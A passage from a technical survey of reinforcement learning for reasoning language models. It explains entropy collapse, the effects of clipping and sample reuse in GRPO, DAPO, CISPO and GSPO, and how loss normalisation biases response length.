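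Yu and colleagues also looked for this loss in the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models from their comparison of six RLVR objectives. They grouped valid solutions by core strategy. Every trained model for which they had enough data used a narrower range of strategies in its correct solutions than before training. They ran each setting with only one seed, but the change was in the same direction as in the example.

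Rewarding correct answers can also raise entropy. If A were wrong and B and C correct, the same policy-gradient step would raise entropy from 0.898 to 0.960, because it would take probability from A, the most common strategy.

### Covariance in real training runs

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming tasks. The main runs had no KL penalty or entropy bonus. Entropy fell sharply at the start of every run, then declined slowly towards zero. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates, and more than 93% of each had occurred by update 800.

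To test the theory, the team measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, making one update per batch. They treated each complete response as a single option and divided its log-probability by its length. The covariance stayed positive throughout and roughly tracked the rate at which entropy fell, high at first and lower later. It was larger for easy questions than for hard ones. This makes sense because the model's most probable response is usually correct on an easy question but often wrong on a hard one.

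Later measurements are mixed. Yu and colleagues found that the covariance formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between neighbouring checkpoints in 95.5% of cases, excluding a failed run. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found almost no relationship between covariance and entropy loss from one training step to the next. With one update per batch, their rank correlation was −0.04 or −0.05, depending on the version of the formula, while the theory predicts a clearly positive value.

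The paper suggests that the optimiser is responsible. The theory assumes plain gradient steps, while language-model training normally uses AdamW, which rescales each weight's update according to its past gradients. Differences in measurement probably matter too, because a slow trend can show up in smoothed curves or across distant checkpoints but be lost in the noise between single steps. The general formula, which uses the actual changes in logits, therefore has better support than the second step, which infers those changes from advantages.

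### The entropy-performance law

Cui and colleagues also found a simple relationship between entropy and accuracy on held-out problems:

$$R=-a\,e^{\mathcal H}+b$$

R is accuracy, ℋ is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its predicted ceiling of b − a. On this curve, most of the gain comes early. If entropy starts at 0.5, accuracy has made about 84% of its predicted gain by the time entropy falls to 0.1.

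The curve fit the results closely for all the models. After fitting it to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models, the team predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three algorithms gave nearly the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. The curve's constants changed smoothly with model size and also depended on the training data.

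A good forecast does not prove that the model must give up entropy to gain accuracy. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a curve with two adjustable constants could fit the relationship between them even if neither caused the other. Cui and colleagues interpret the relationship as trading entropy for reward, but they limit the law to training without entropy control and say it may not be universal. Other teams had already seen different entropy patterns with other models or with data not generated by the current policy.

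There is some evidence for such a ceiling. In an experiment from *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), GRPO's entropy had mostly disappeared after about 175 steps, and its test score stopped improving at around the same time. A run that kept its entropy stable continued to improve. One reason may be that a nearly deterministic model has little left to learn from its own samples. If a token already has probability 0.99, reinforcing it changes its logit by only 0.01 times the product of the advantage and the step size. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) also cites a theoretical result that policy entropy limits the size of the gradient.

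The strongest evidence that a model can gain accuracy without losing entropy comes from *Revisiting Entropy*, which used an automatically adjusted entropy bonus to hold the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B near 0.366, its value before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for standard GRPO. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, though, the advantage was only 0.4 percentage points (45.4% compared with 45.0%).

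Among the 3-billion-parameter models that Yu and colleagues trained, the one with the best average accuracy had one of the lowest final entropies. Another method drove entropy almost to zero in the first quarter of training, yet its models scored 61% and 71% on a 500-problem sample of MATH. These scores are consistent with the law, which allows good accuracy at zero entropy, but they suggest that its curve can't be used to rank runs with different objectives. The predicted ceiling is best understood as a forecast for one standard recipe rather than a limit on what the model could learn.

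### Positive and negative advantages

Under the covariance account, entropy can fall when training reinforces likely tokens or penalises unlikely ones. *Revisiting Entropy* attributes collapse mainly to reinforcing likely tokens. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with 16 rollouts per question, and compared standard GRPO with runs that excluded either all negative or all positive advantages. They repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

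| Advantages used in training | Final entropy, Qwen | Final entropy, Llama | Average mathematics accuracy, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.018 | 0.038 | 45.0% |
| Zero or positive | 0.015 | 0.028 | 42.3% |
| Zero or negative | 0.884 | 2.180 | 42.7% |

Learning only from correct responses reduced entropy to near zero, as standard GRPO did, while learning only from wrong ones kept it high. Learning from both gave higher accuracy than learning from either alone.

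According to the paper, likely tokens come up most often in the samples, so positive advantages mostly raise their probability at the expense of the alternatives. Negative advantages mostly take probability from likely tokens and spread it over the alternatives. An earlier version of *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* adds that penalties on unlikely tokens should matter less, because the model rarely samples them.

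This explanation is incomplete. In the three-strategy example, learning only from the positive advantages changes the logits by 0.006, 0.003 and −0.009 on average, while learning only from the negative ones changes them by 0.054, 0.027 and −0.081. The penalties on C therefore account for nine-tenths of the expected entropy loss. Both changes point in exactly the same direction, and this is true for any question with rewards of 0 and 1, because adding a constant to every advantage leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged.

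The gap between 0.015 and 0.884 must come from something this calculation leaves out. The experiment made four updates on each batch, which can further raise the probability of the sampled responses relative to equally good ones that were not sampled. Clipping, the optimiser and shared weights could also contribute. The experiment is good evidence of what happens under a common training recipe, but it does not show that positive advantages cause collapse under every recipe.

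GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, so it may seem that increases and decreases in entropy should cancel. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, explain why they don't. Their analysis drops the assumption of independent logits and requires only small updates. In simplified form, their result is

$$\text{entropy change}\ \propto\ -\,\text{advantage}\times(\text{log-likelihood of the response}-\text{baseline})$$

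The baseline depends on how the update changes the probabilities of the other possible tokens. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, correct responses consistently had higher likelihoods than wrong ones. The entropy lost by reinforcing correct responses therefore outweighed the entropy gained by penalising wrong ones. This is close to the covariance argument, since both depend on rewards going to likely responses.

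Penalties for incorrect reasoning may still matter at particular stages. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) studied Qwen2.5-7B and found signs that they are important early in training, when performance rises rapidly. In that stage, entropy fell most at tokens unrelated to the task, so some of the early loss may come from usefully removing irrelevant text.

### Diversity of the training questions

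The training problems also affect how fast variety disappears. *Revisiting Entropy* compared the full set of about 17,000 problems with subsets ranging from 10,001 problems down to 616. For each size, the team chose one subset at random and another, which should be less diverse, from the largest clusters of similar problems.

Final entropy was 0.118 with the full set. With 616 problems, it was 0.029 for the random subset and 0.024 for the clustered one. The clustered subset ended with lower entropy than the random one at four of the five sizes and higher entropy at 5,031 problems, though the differences were mostly small.

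The effect of size is clearer than the effect of similarity, but repetition could also explain it. If the runs had equal numbers of training steps, the model saw each of the 616 problems far more often than it saw each problem in the full set. Repeated practice makes a question easier, and Cui and colleagues found that easy questions have higher covariance. Low diversity did not hurt average accuracy here. The model trained on 616 clustered problems scored 45.1% on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for the full set.

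### Which tokens change entropy?

Although all tokens in a response share one advantage, they affect entropy differently. Two papers from 2026 derive the same formula for the effect of one sampled token: Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, and Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*. If the model samples token a and the response has advantage Â, then

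$$\Delta\mathcal H\approx-\eta\,\hat A\,\Phi(a),\qquad \Phi(a)=\pi_a(\log\pi_a+\mathcal H)-\sum_v\pi_v^2(\log\pi_v+\mathcal H)$$

The first part of Φ measures the effect of changing the sampled token's own logit. The sum accounts for the opposite changes to all the logits that follow from the same update. Φ is positive for tokens above a certain probability and negative for those below it, so there are four cases:

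| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

In the three-strategy example, Φ is 0.134 for A, −0.190 for B and −0.238 for C. With an advantage and step size of 1, reinforcing A would lower entropy by about 0.134, and reinforcing B would increase it by about 0.190. Reinforcing B therefore helps preserve variety, but the model samples A twice as often.

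It is tempting to conclude that sampling likely tokens more often is enough to cause collapse. Luo and colleagues prove otherwise. The average of Φ over the model's own samples is always zero:

$$\sum_a\pi_a\,\Phi(a)=0$$

If every sample had the same advantage, the frequent decreases in entropy from A would exactly balance the rarer but larger increases from B and C. To first order, entropy is expected to rise or fall only when advantages depend on which token the model chose. This agrees with the covariance account and corrects the simpler explanation based on sampling frequency.

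The balance also helps explain figures that Cui and colleagues reported for Qwen2.5-7B at the first training step. They gave each token a covariance score by subtracting the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiplying the two differences. The score averaged 5.65 for the highest 0.02% of tokens, 0.152 for the top half and 0.003 for all tokens, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146. The positive and negative scores almost cancel, and the small positive remainder lowers entropy step after step.

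Luo and colleagues argue that collapse then reinforces itself. As the model grows more certain, it samples fewer of the unlikely tokens whose reinforcement would raise entropy, so the next update does less to counter the decline. They also argue that, for long responses and large batches, slightly changing the weight of those tokens should reverse the decline. Several remedies rely on this effect, including their own reweighting method and the two methods from Cui and colleagues that limit updates on high-covariance tokens.

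Zhang and colleagues call the signed effect of a token's update on entropy its entropy polarity. They found that it closely followed measured changes in entropy during training, and that a small fraction of tokens accounted for much of the total effect. When they trained with only the updates that increase entropy, outputs stayed varied but learning was weaker. With only the updates that lower it, reward rose early, but entropy fell quickly and later exploration suffered.

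Updates that raised entropy often involved connecting words such as "and", "that" and "first", where a sentence can continue in many ways. Updates that lowered entropy more often involved words such as "find", "product" and "final", which tend to be part of formulaic reasoning or lead towards an answer.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, add up the predicted entropy increases and decreases across all tokens in a batch. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the decreases strongly outweighed the increases during the first 50 steps, while entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero. The predicted net change moved towards zero once little entropy remained.

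Their formula is a different approximation that weights each token by (1 − π_a)² and has no term like the sum in Φ, so it does not satisfy the balance that Luo and colleagues proved. If all three strategies in the example had an advantage of 1, the formula would predict entropy to rise by about 0.12, but the expected change is zero. The measured imbalance is therefore better evidence of its direction than of its exact size.

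Xu and colleagues also compared eight updates per batch with a single update on fresh rollouts. Entropy fell close to zero in both cases, along very similar curves. Reusing old samples can speed up collapse, but in this setting the model lost its variety even without reuse.

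## How do clipping and reused samples speed up the loss of variety?

A model can lose variety even when every update uses fresh rollouts. When a run makes several updates on each batch, the clip in the GRPO objective also takes effect, and it holds back unlikely tokens much more than likely ones.

### What the clip does to a rare token

Suppose a base model gives the word "wait" a probability of 0.01 at some point in a solution, and the rollout that contains it is correct. The team splits the batch into 16 portions and makes one update on each. This rollout is in the sixth portion.

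1. In the first update, every importance ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect.
2. By the sixth update, the model has learned from other correct rollouts that contain "wait". All contexts share the same weights, so the word's probability has risen here too, say to 0.013.
3. The ratio is now 1.3. With ε = 0.2, the objective is flat above a probability of 0.012, so "wait" adds nothing to this update, even though it was part of a correct solution.

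A token that started at a probability of 0.9 has a nominal limit of 1.08. No probability can exceed 1, so the clip never stops a correct rollout from pushing this token towards certainty. *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, uses these two starting probabilities to explain why the clip restricts exploration. The team found that the tokens that reached the upper limit in training had an average probability below 0.2.

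The difference is clearest in the logits. The table shows how far a token's logit must move to reach each limit at ε = 0.2 if the other logits stay the same.

| Starting probability | Upper limit | Rise in logit needed | Lower limit | Fall in logit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | none | – | 0.72 | 1.25 |

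Rare tokens reach either limit after a small change in probability, and tokens with a probability above 0.83 can never reach the upper one. A token's probability can still move past a limit, because clipping removes only the clipped sample's own gradient, and updates from other samples can change the probability further.

### More updates per batch

Reusing samples saves a lot of time. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 1,000 training steps of a 32-billion-parameter model took 309 hours, including 223 for generating rollouts and 27 for updating the weights. For a smaller model, making four updates per batch instead of one barely changed the total time.

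The team tested how this affects entropy using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. This model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the experiments are RLVR but not zero RL. The baseline made one update on each batch of 64 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. Other runs made two or four updates per batch, either by splitting the batch into portions or by going through all of it repeatedly.

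With two or four updates, entropy fell very low within a few training steps, and scores on AIME and a programming benchmark stopped improving consistently. With one update, entropy declined gradually, and scores rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

Splitting a batch also makes each update noisier, because it uses less data. To separate this effect from that of reuse, He and colleagues trained with one update per batch, using batches of only 32 and 16 questions. Neither run collapsed early, and both eventually overtook the runs that reused samples with the same amount of data per update. Increasing the batch to 256 questions while still making four updates did not help, and entropy may have fallen even faster.

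Extra training can explain at most part of the difference. Four updates per batch amount to four times as much training per step, but the baseline ran for 2,700 steps and so made many more updates than the other runs needed to collapse.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model. The accuracy figures below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

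| Updates per batch | Final entropy | Average accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |

Going from one update to four raised the training reward by about 0.1, or 10 percentage points of accuracy on the training problems. On new problems, average accuracy rose by less than one point and pass@64 fell by three. The extra updates therefore mostly improved accuracy on problems the model had practised. Both studies found that reuse speeds up the loss of entropy, but their results differ on whether it lowers average test accuracy.

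The main counterexample comes from Xu and colleagues, who found almost the same entropy curve with one update per batch as with eight. However, they used a learning rate of 2.83 × 10⁻⁶ with one update and 1 × 10⁻⁶ with eight, and the larger steps could have offset some of the benefit of fresh samples.

### DAPO's higher upper limit

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) gives the two clipping limits separate values. It leaves ε_low at 0.2 and raises ε_high to 0.28, so a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.0128, rather than 0.012, before clipping stops pushing it higher. This small difference compounds over batches. If the limits were strict caps and a token reached its cap in every batch, its probability would take 22 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 with the old limit and 16 with the new one.

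The team trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. In each round, they sampled 16 rollouts for each of 512 questions and made 16 updates. Entropy fell quickly with the ordinary clipping limit, and the responses in some groups became nearly identical. When the team used a higher limit, entropy stayed higher and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved.

The complete DAPO method reached 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's own zero RL run on the same base model, and it used half as many training steps. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the three-point lead amounts to about one problem, although DAPO's score is an average over 32 attempts at each. DAPO also samples extra questions to replace the uniform groups it discards, so halving the steps did not necessarily halve the compute.

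The higher limit accounts for only a small part of the result. Plain GRPO scored 30%, and the team then added its changes one at a time. Leaving overlong responses out of the loss raised the score to 36%, and the higher limit then raised it to 38%. The last change, filtering out uniform groups, produced the largest gain, from 42% to 50%. The team tested only one order, so the figures don't measure how much each change would contribute alone. For instance, more varied rollouts may have made the later changes more effective.

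### How high can the limit go?

DeepSeek used a far higher limit, ε = 10, in the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, which followed some supervised fine-tuning. A token could therefore become 11 times as likely, for example going from 0.01 to 0.11, before clipping cut off its gradient. The lower limit was 1 − 10 = −9, but a ratio of two probabilities can't be negative, so there was effectively no lower clip. DeepSeek divided each set of 8,192 rollouts into 16 portions and used each portion once. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that setting ε too low cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while setting it too high may make training unstable.

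A much smaller increase in ε_high can also be too large. He et al. raised it from the usual 0.2 in a setup with four updates per batch, where training had collapsed at 0.2. Values of 0.25 and 0.265 prevented early collapse and improved test scores, but DAPO's value of 0.28 made entropy rise sharply and gave no improvement. Even at 0.25 and 0.265, entropy fell faster than with one update per batch.

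Yet the higher limit of 0.28 worked well in *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which used no KL penalty or entropy bonus. *JustRL* trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for 4,380 steps, also with four updates per batch. Late in training, entropy moved between 1.0 and 1.6 without drifting in either direction. The model's average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 54.9%. With the same settings, a second 1.5-billion-parameter model's average rose from 56.7% to 64.3%.

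Both 1.5-billion-parameter models had learned long-form reasoning from larger models before reinforcement learning began. Their stability is therefore weak evidence about zero RL, where a base model must first discover how to reason at length. Both runs also used the higher limit, so we can't tell from them whether entropy would have collapsed without it. However, the 7-billion-parameter run behaved differently, which suggests that no single limit suits every model, dataset and batch size.

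### The upper and lower limits pull in opposite directions

Reinforcing an unlikely token raises entropy, and penalising one lowers it. Since both clipping limits mainly affect unlikely tokens, the upper limit mostly blocks updates that would add variety, while the lower limit mostly blocks updates that would remove it. Xu and colleagues found this pattern when they added up the predicted entropy effects of the clipped tokens at each training step.

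Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect by making rewards random. Such rewards carry no information about which answers are good, so without a clip the expected first-order change in entropy is zero. With a clip, their formula for the policy gradient becomes, in terms of the token score Φ from the previous section,

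$$\Delta\mathcal H\ \propto\ q\,\mathbb E[\Phi\mid\text{above the upper limit}]-p\,\mathbb E[\Phi\mid\text{below the lower limit}]$$

where q and p are the probabilities of sampling a token above the upper limit or below the lower one. Φ is negative for unlikely tokens. If the tokens beyond the limits are mostly unlikely, the upper clip therefore lowers entropy and the lower clip raises it. This is not true of every distribution. It depends on pretrained models placing most of their probability on a few tokens in each context.

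The derivation assumes independent logits and plain gradient steps, but entropy also moved in the predicted directions in the team's experiments with ordinary mathematics rewards. Park and colleagues could prevent entropy collapse and improve pass@k by adjusting the clipping limits. Their result also helps explain reports that random rewards can improve benchmark scores, because clipping alone, at typical settings, can lower a model's entropy and make it more likely to give the answers it already gave most often.

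*Revisiting Entropy* changed one limit at a time in runs with four updates per batch:

| Setting | ε_low | ε_high | Final entropy | Average accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Looser upper limit | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Looser lower limit | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Tighter lower limit | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
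| No clip | – | – | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

Entropy always changed in the direction that Park and colleagues predict. Loosening the upper clipping limit changed entropy by far the most, but it did not improve average accuracy. More surprisingly, training without clipping was stable and as accurate as standard training.

The run without a clip also helps separate the effect of clipping from that of reuse. Entropy ended at 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.067 with four updates and no clip, and 0.018 with four updates and the standard clip. In this set-up, clipping made the loss of variety worse, but entropy fell a long way even without it.

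The limits may also affect how quickly variety can return. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if no token's ratio exceeds 1 + ε_high, the new entropy in a given context is at most 1 + ε_high times the old one. With the standard limit, an entropy of 0.05 could then rise to at most 0.06 in one round. If no ratio falls below 1 − ε_low, entropy can't drop below 1 − ε_low times its old value. In practice, some ratios go beyond the limits, so entropy can change by more than these bounds allow.

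*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* makes the clipping limits depend on a token's probability. Entropy rose steadily with an upper limit that was looser for unlikely tokens and tighter for likely ones, and it fell steadily with a lower limit that was tighter for likely tokens. The fall fits the same account, since penalising likely tokens raises entropy and the tighter lower limit restricts those penalties.

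### CISPO keeps every token in the update

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that GRPO failed to encourage long reasoning in its zero RL experiments. It traces much of the problem to words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", which often begin a new line of reasoning. The base model gave these words low probabilities, so their ratios rose quickly and clipping excluded them from further updates after the first. Raising the upper limit helped less than the team wanted. MiniMax and DAPO both made 16 updates per batch, so the number of updates alone doesn't explain the difference in results.

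MiniMax's alternative is Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO), where IS stands for importance sampling. It limits how much weight a token gets, but never removes the token:

$$\mathcal J_{\text{CISPO}}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\mathrm{sg}(\hat\rho_{i,t})\,\hat A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}|o_i|}\right],\qquad \hat\rho_{i,t}=\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})$$

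The stop-gradient operator sg makes the software treat the capped ratio as a fixed number. The gradient then comes only from the log-probability, so it does not vanish when the ratio reaches the cap.

If the token that started at 0.01 has reached 0.015, its ratio is 1.5. In a correct rollout, both standard GRPO and DAPO would stop raising its probability. CISPO would keep raising it, with a weight of 1.5 or the cap, whichever is lower. Tang and colleagues, who used this kind of objective for Ring-Zero, set the cap at 5.

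CISPO as MiniMax used it sets no lower limit on a token's weight. If a token in a wrong rollout has fallen to half its original probability, GRPO would stop updating it, but CISPO would keep pushing it down with a weight of 0.5. CISPO therefore keeps the updates that restore rare tokens, but also some that suppress them. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a later version that still has an upper cap and a lower bound of zero.

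In a zero RL comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO scored higher on AIME 2024 than GRPO and DAPO after the same number of steps, and matched DAPO in half the steps. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO performed best in the long run among recent algorithms. But *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) reports that training can become unstable when an objective, like CISPO's, does not remove the gradients of tokens that have moved too far.

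### GSPO uses one ratio per response

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team developed, does not clip individual tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that GRPO misuses importance ratios. Such ratios are meant to correct for the difference between two policies on average, over many samples. GRPO has only one sampled token in each context, so its ratios mostly add noise, which builds up over long responses. The reward also belongs to the whole response, so they calculate a single ratio for the whole response:

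$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

The response-level ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If it passes the relevant clipping limit, the whole response drops out of the update. Otherwise, all the response's tokens get the same weight, so a rare token does not drop out just because its own probability has changed.

Averaging brings the ratio very close to 1, so GSPO needs much narrower limits. The team set them at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it. In a 1,000-token response, if one token's probability rose by half and nothing else changed, the ratio would be 1.000405, just past the upper limit. In a 10,000-token response, the same change would leave the ratio well within the limit.

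The experiments started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and made four updates per batch. GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO, yet the model trained with GSPO improved more for the same amount of computation. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that GRPO's token-level signal is noisy.

GSPO's benefit may come from leaving out responses whose probabilities have changed too much, rather than from weighting responses by their probability ratios. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO-style training with a version that kept the clip on whole responses but removed the ratio weights. The two reward curves mostly overlapped, though this result is preliminary.

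### Faster learning, less stability

In Ring-Zero, Tang and colleagues compared GRPO, DAPO, CISPO and GSPO in zero RL, applying each to their 104-billion-parameter base model with the same data and learning rate.

| Method | Speed of learning | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO | Fastest of the first three | Most prone to entropy collapse and instability |
| DAPO | Faster than GRPO | Less stable than GRPO |
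| GRPO | Slowest of the first three | Most stable of the first three |
| GSPO | Little growth in response length | Entropy stayed high |

CISPO and DAPO quickly reduced the share of questions on which every rollout failed, and their responses lengthened sooner. Tang and colleagues attribute both the speed and the instability to the extra weight these methods give to unlikely tokens. A base model needs that weight to develop reasoning it rarely produces, but the larger updates also make training harder to control.

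DAPO's place in this ranking is surprising because its higher limit is meant to protect entropy. Faster learning may make the training questions easy sooner, and easy questions tend to reduce entropy more. For CISPO, the missing lower limit could also contribute. The comparison covers only one base model and doesn't test either explanation.

Tang and colleagues used CISPO despite its instability, and added a KL penalty and other measures to control it. They considered GSPO unsuitable for the first phase of training because it gave the model little incentive to write longer responses. Zheng and colleagues had tested GSPO on a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, where this weakness would matter less.

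## Why do responses shrink or grow without limit?

A reward for the final answer does not depend on length, yet training can make responses much longer or shorter. Some of the change comes from the task, because harder problems take more steps to solve. The rest comes from the loss, whose formula determines how much weight a token gets in short and long responses.

### How the loss weights tokens

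Standard GRPO averages the loss over each response's tokens, so every response has the same total weight, and a token counts for less in a long response than in a short one. A token-level loss weights all tokens equally, so a response's total weight grows with its length.

Suppose a model writes answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens, with an advantage of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table uses a fixed divisor of 1,000 for the token-level loss. A different divisor would scale all the token-level values equally.

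| Answer | Per-response division: each token | Whole answer | Token-level loss: each token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +1 | +0.001 | +0.1 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +1 | +0.001 | +1 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −1 | −0.001 | −0.1 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −1 | −0.001 | −1 |

If one response is ten times as long as another, dividing each response's loss by its length gives each token in the longer one a tenth of the weight. Training therefore reinforces each token more strongly when a correct answer is short and penalises each token less when a wrong answer is long. This favours brevity in correct answers and length in wrong ones.

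The totals for whole answers suggest that a token-level loss favours long correct answers, but a long answer also has more tokens whose probabilities must change. In the first update after sampling, a response contributes this gradient under per-response division:

$$\frac{\hat A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})=\frac{\hat A_i}{|o_i|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$$

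A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so dividing that sum by the response's length |o| has the same effect as replacing the advantage Â with Â/|o|. With a fixed divisor, all advantages shrink by the same factor, and the loss has no built-in preference for shorter or longer responses.

### Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias in GRPO. They argued that it could explain part of the growth in response length that many researchers had taken as a sign that a model was learning to reason. They also found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's published formula does not include it.

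Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), makes two changes. It divides by a constant C, such as the token limit, and it no longer divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation:

$$J_i=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}L_{i,t},\qquad \hat A_i=r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

The second change removes the extra weight GRPO gives to questions that nearly all or nearly none of the rollouts answer correctly. Liu and colleagues also left out the KL penalty.

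One experiment compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In both runs, responses grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to rise more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's incorrect responses were much shorter than GRPO's, and accuracy was about the same.

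The team saw a similar pattern with a Llama-3.2-3B model given extra pretraining in mathematics. Under GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, which could easily be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning. Dr. GRPO limited the growth in length without losing accuracy.

Since Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, these comparisons can't show how much of the effect comes from the length term alone. *DAPO* offers some separate evidence from experiments on Qwen2.5-32B, where per-response division let entropy and length rise in an unhealthy way. Very long responses often contained gibberish or repeated words, and the loss penalised each of their tokens only weakly. Switching to a token-level loss made the growth in length healthier and training more stable, but it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 41% to 42%.

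### Ring-Zero's opposite result

Tang and colleagues found what looks like the reverse when they trained their 104-billion-parameter base model. A token-level loss made responses grow substantially, while per-response division kept their length flat, so they switched Ring-Zero from the former to the latter after its first phase.

Ring-Zero's token-level loss adds up the tokens without dividing by response length. It is therefore very close to Dr. GRPO's, but the two experiments differed in other ways:

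| | Dr. GRPO experiment | Ring-Zero experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 104 billion parameters |
| Reward | Correct answer | Correct answer and correct format |
| Division by standard deviation | Only in the GRPO run | In both runs |
| Tokens with large importance ratios | The clip can exclude them | Stay in the update at a capped weight |
| KL penalty | None | β = 0.0001 |
| Length with per-response division | Kept growing | Stayed flat |
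| Length with equal token weights | Growth stayed in check | Kept growing |

Tang and colleagues explain their result by saying that a token-level loss gives more credit to long responses. That explanation covers only correct responses. The same loss also penalises long wrong responses more heavily, so its effect should depend on whether correct or wrong responses are longer.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, derived this dependence for rewards of 0 and 1. In simplified form, a question's contribution to the token-level objective is

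$$\mathcal J_{\text{token}}\ \propto\ \bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+-\bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-$$

T̄₊ and T̄₋ are the average lengths of the correct and wrong responses, and δ̄₊ and δ̄₋ are the average token terms before multiplying by the advantage. If eight correct responses average 500 tokens and eight wrong ones average 1,500, the wrong responses get three times as much weight in total. Per-response division gives the two groups equal weight.

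This could reconcile the two results. A base model that rarely works step by step may answer correctly more often when it writes more, so its correct responses may be longer. A token-level loss would then strengthen long reasoning that per-response division reinforces only weakly. In a model that already reasons at length, wrong responses are often longer, so a token-level loss would mostly suppress long failures. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

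Average length can also stay flat because per-response division shortens correct answers and lengthens wrong ones, and the two effects may cancel out. Liu and colleagues looked separately at wrong answers, but Tang and colleagues compared overall response length, so wrong answers may have grown longer in Ring-Zero too.

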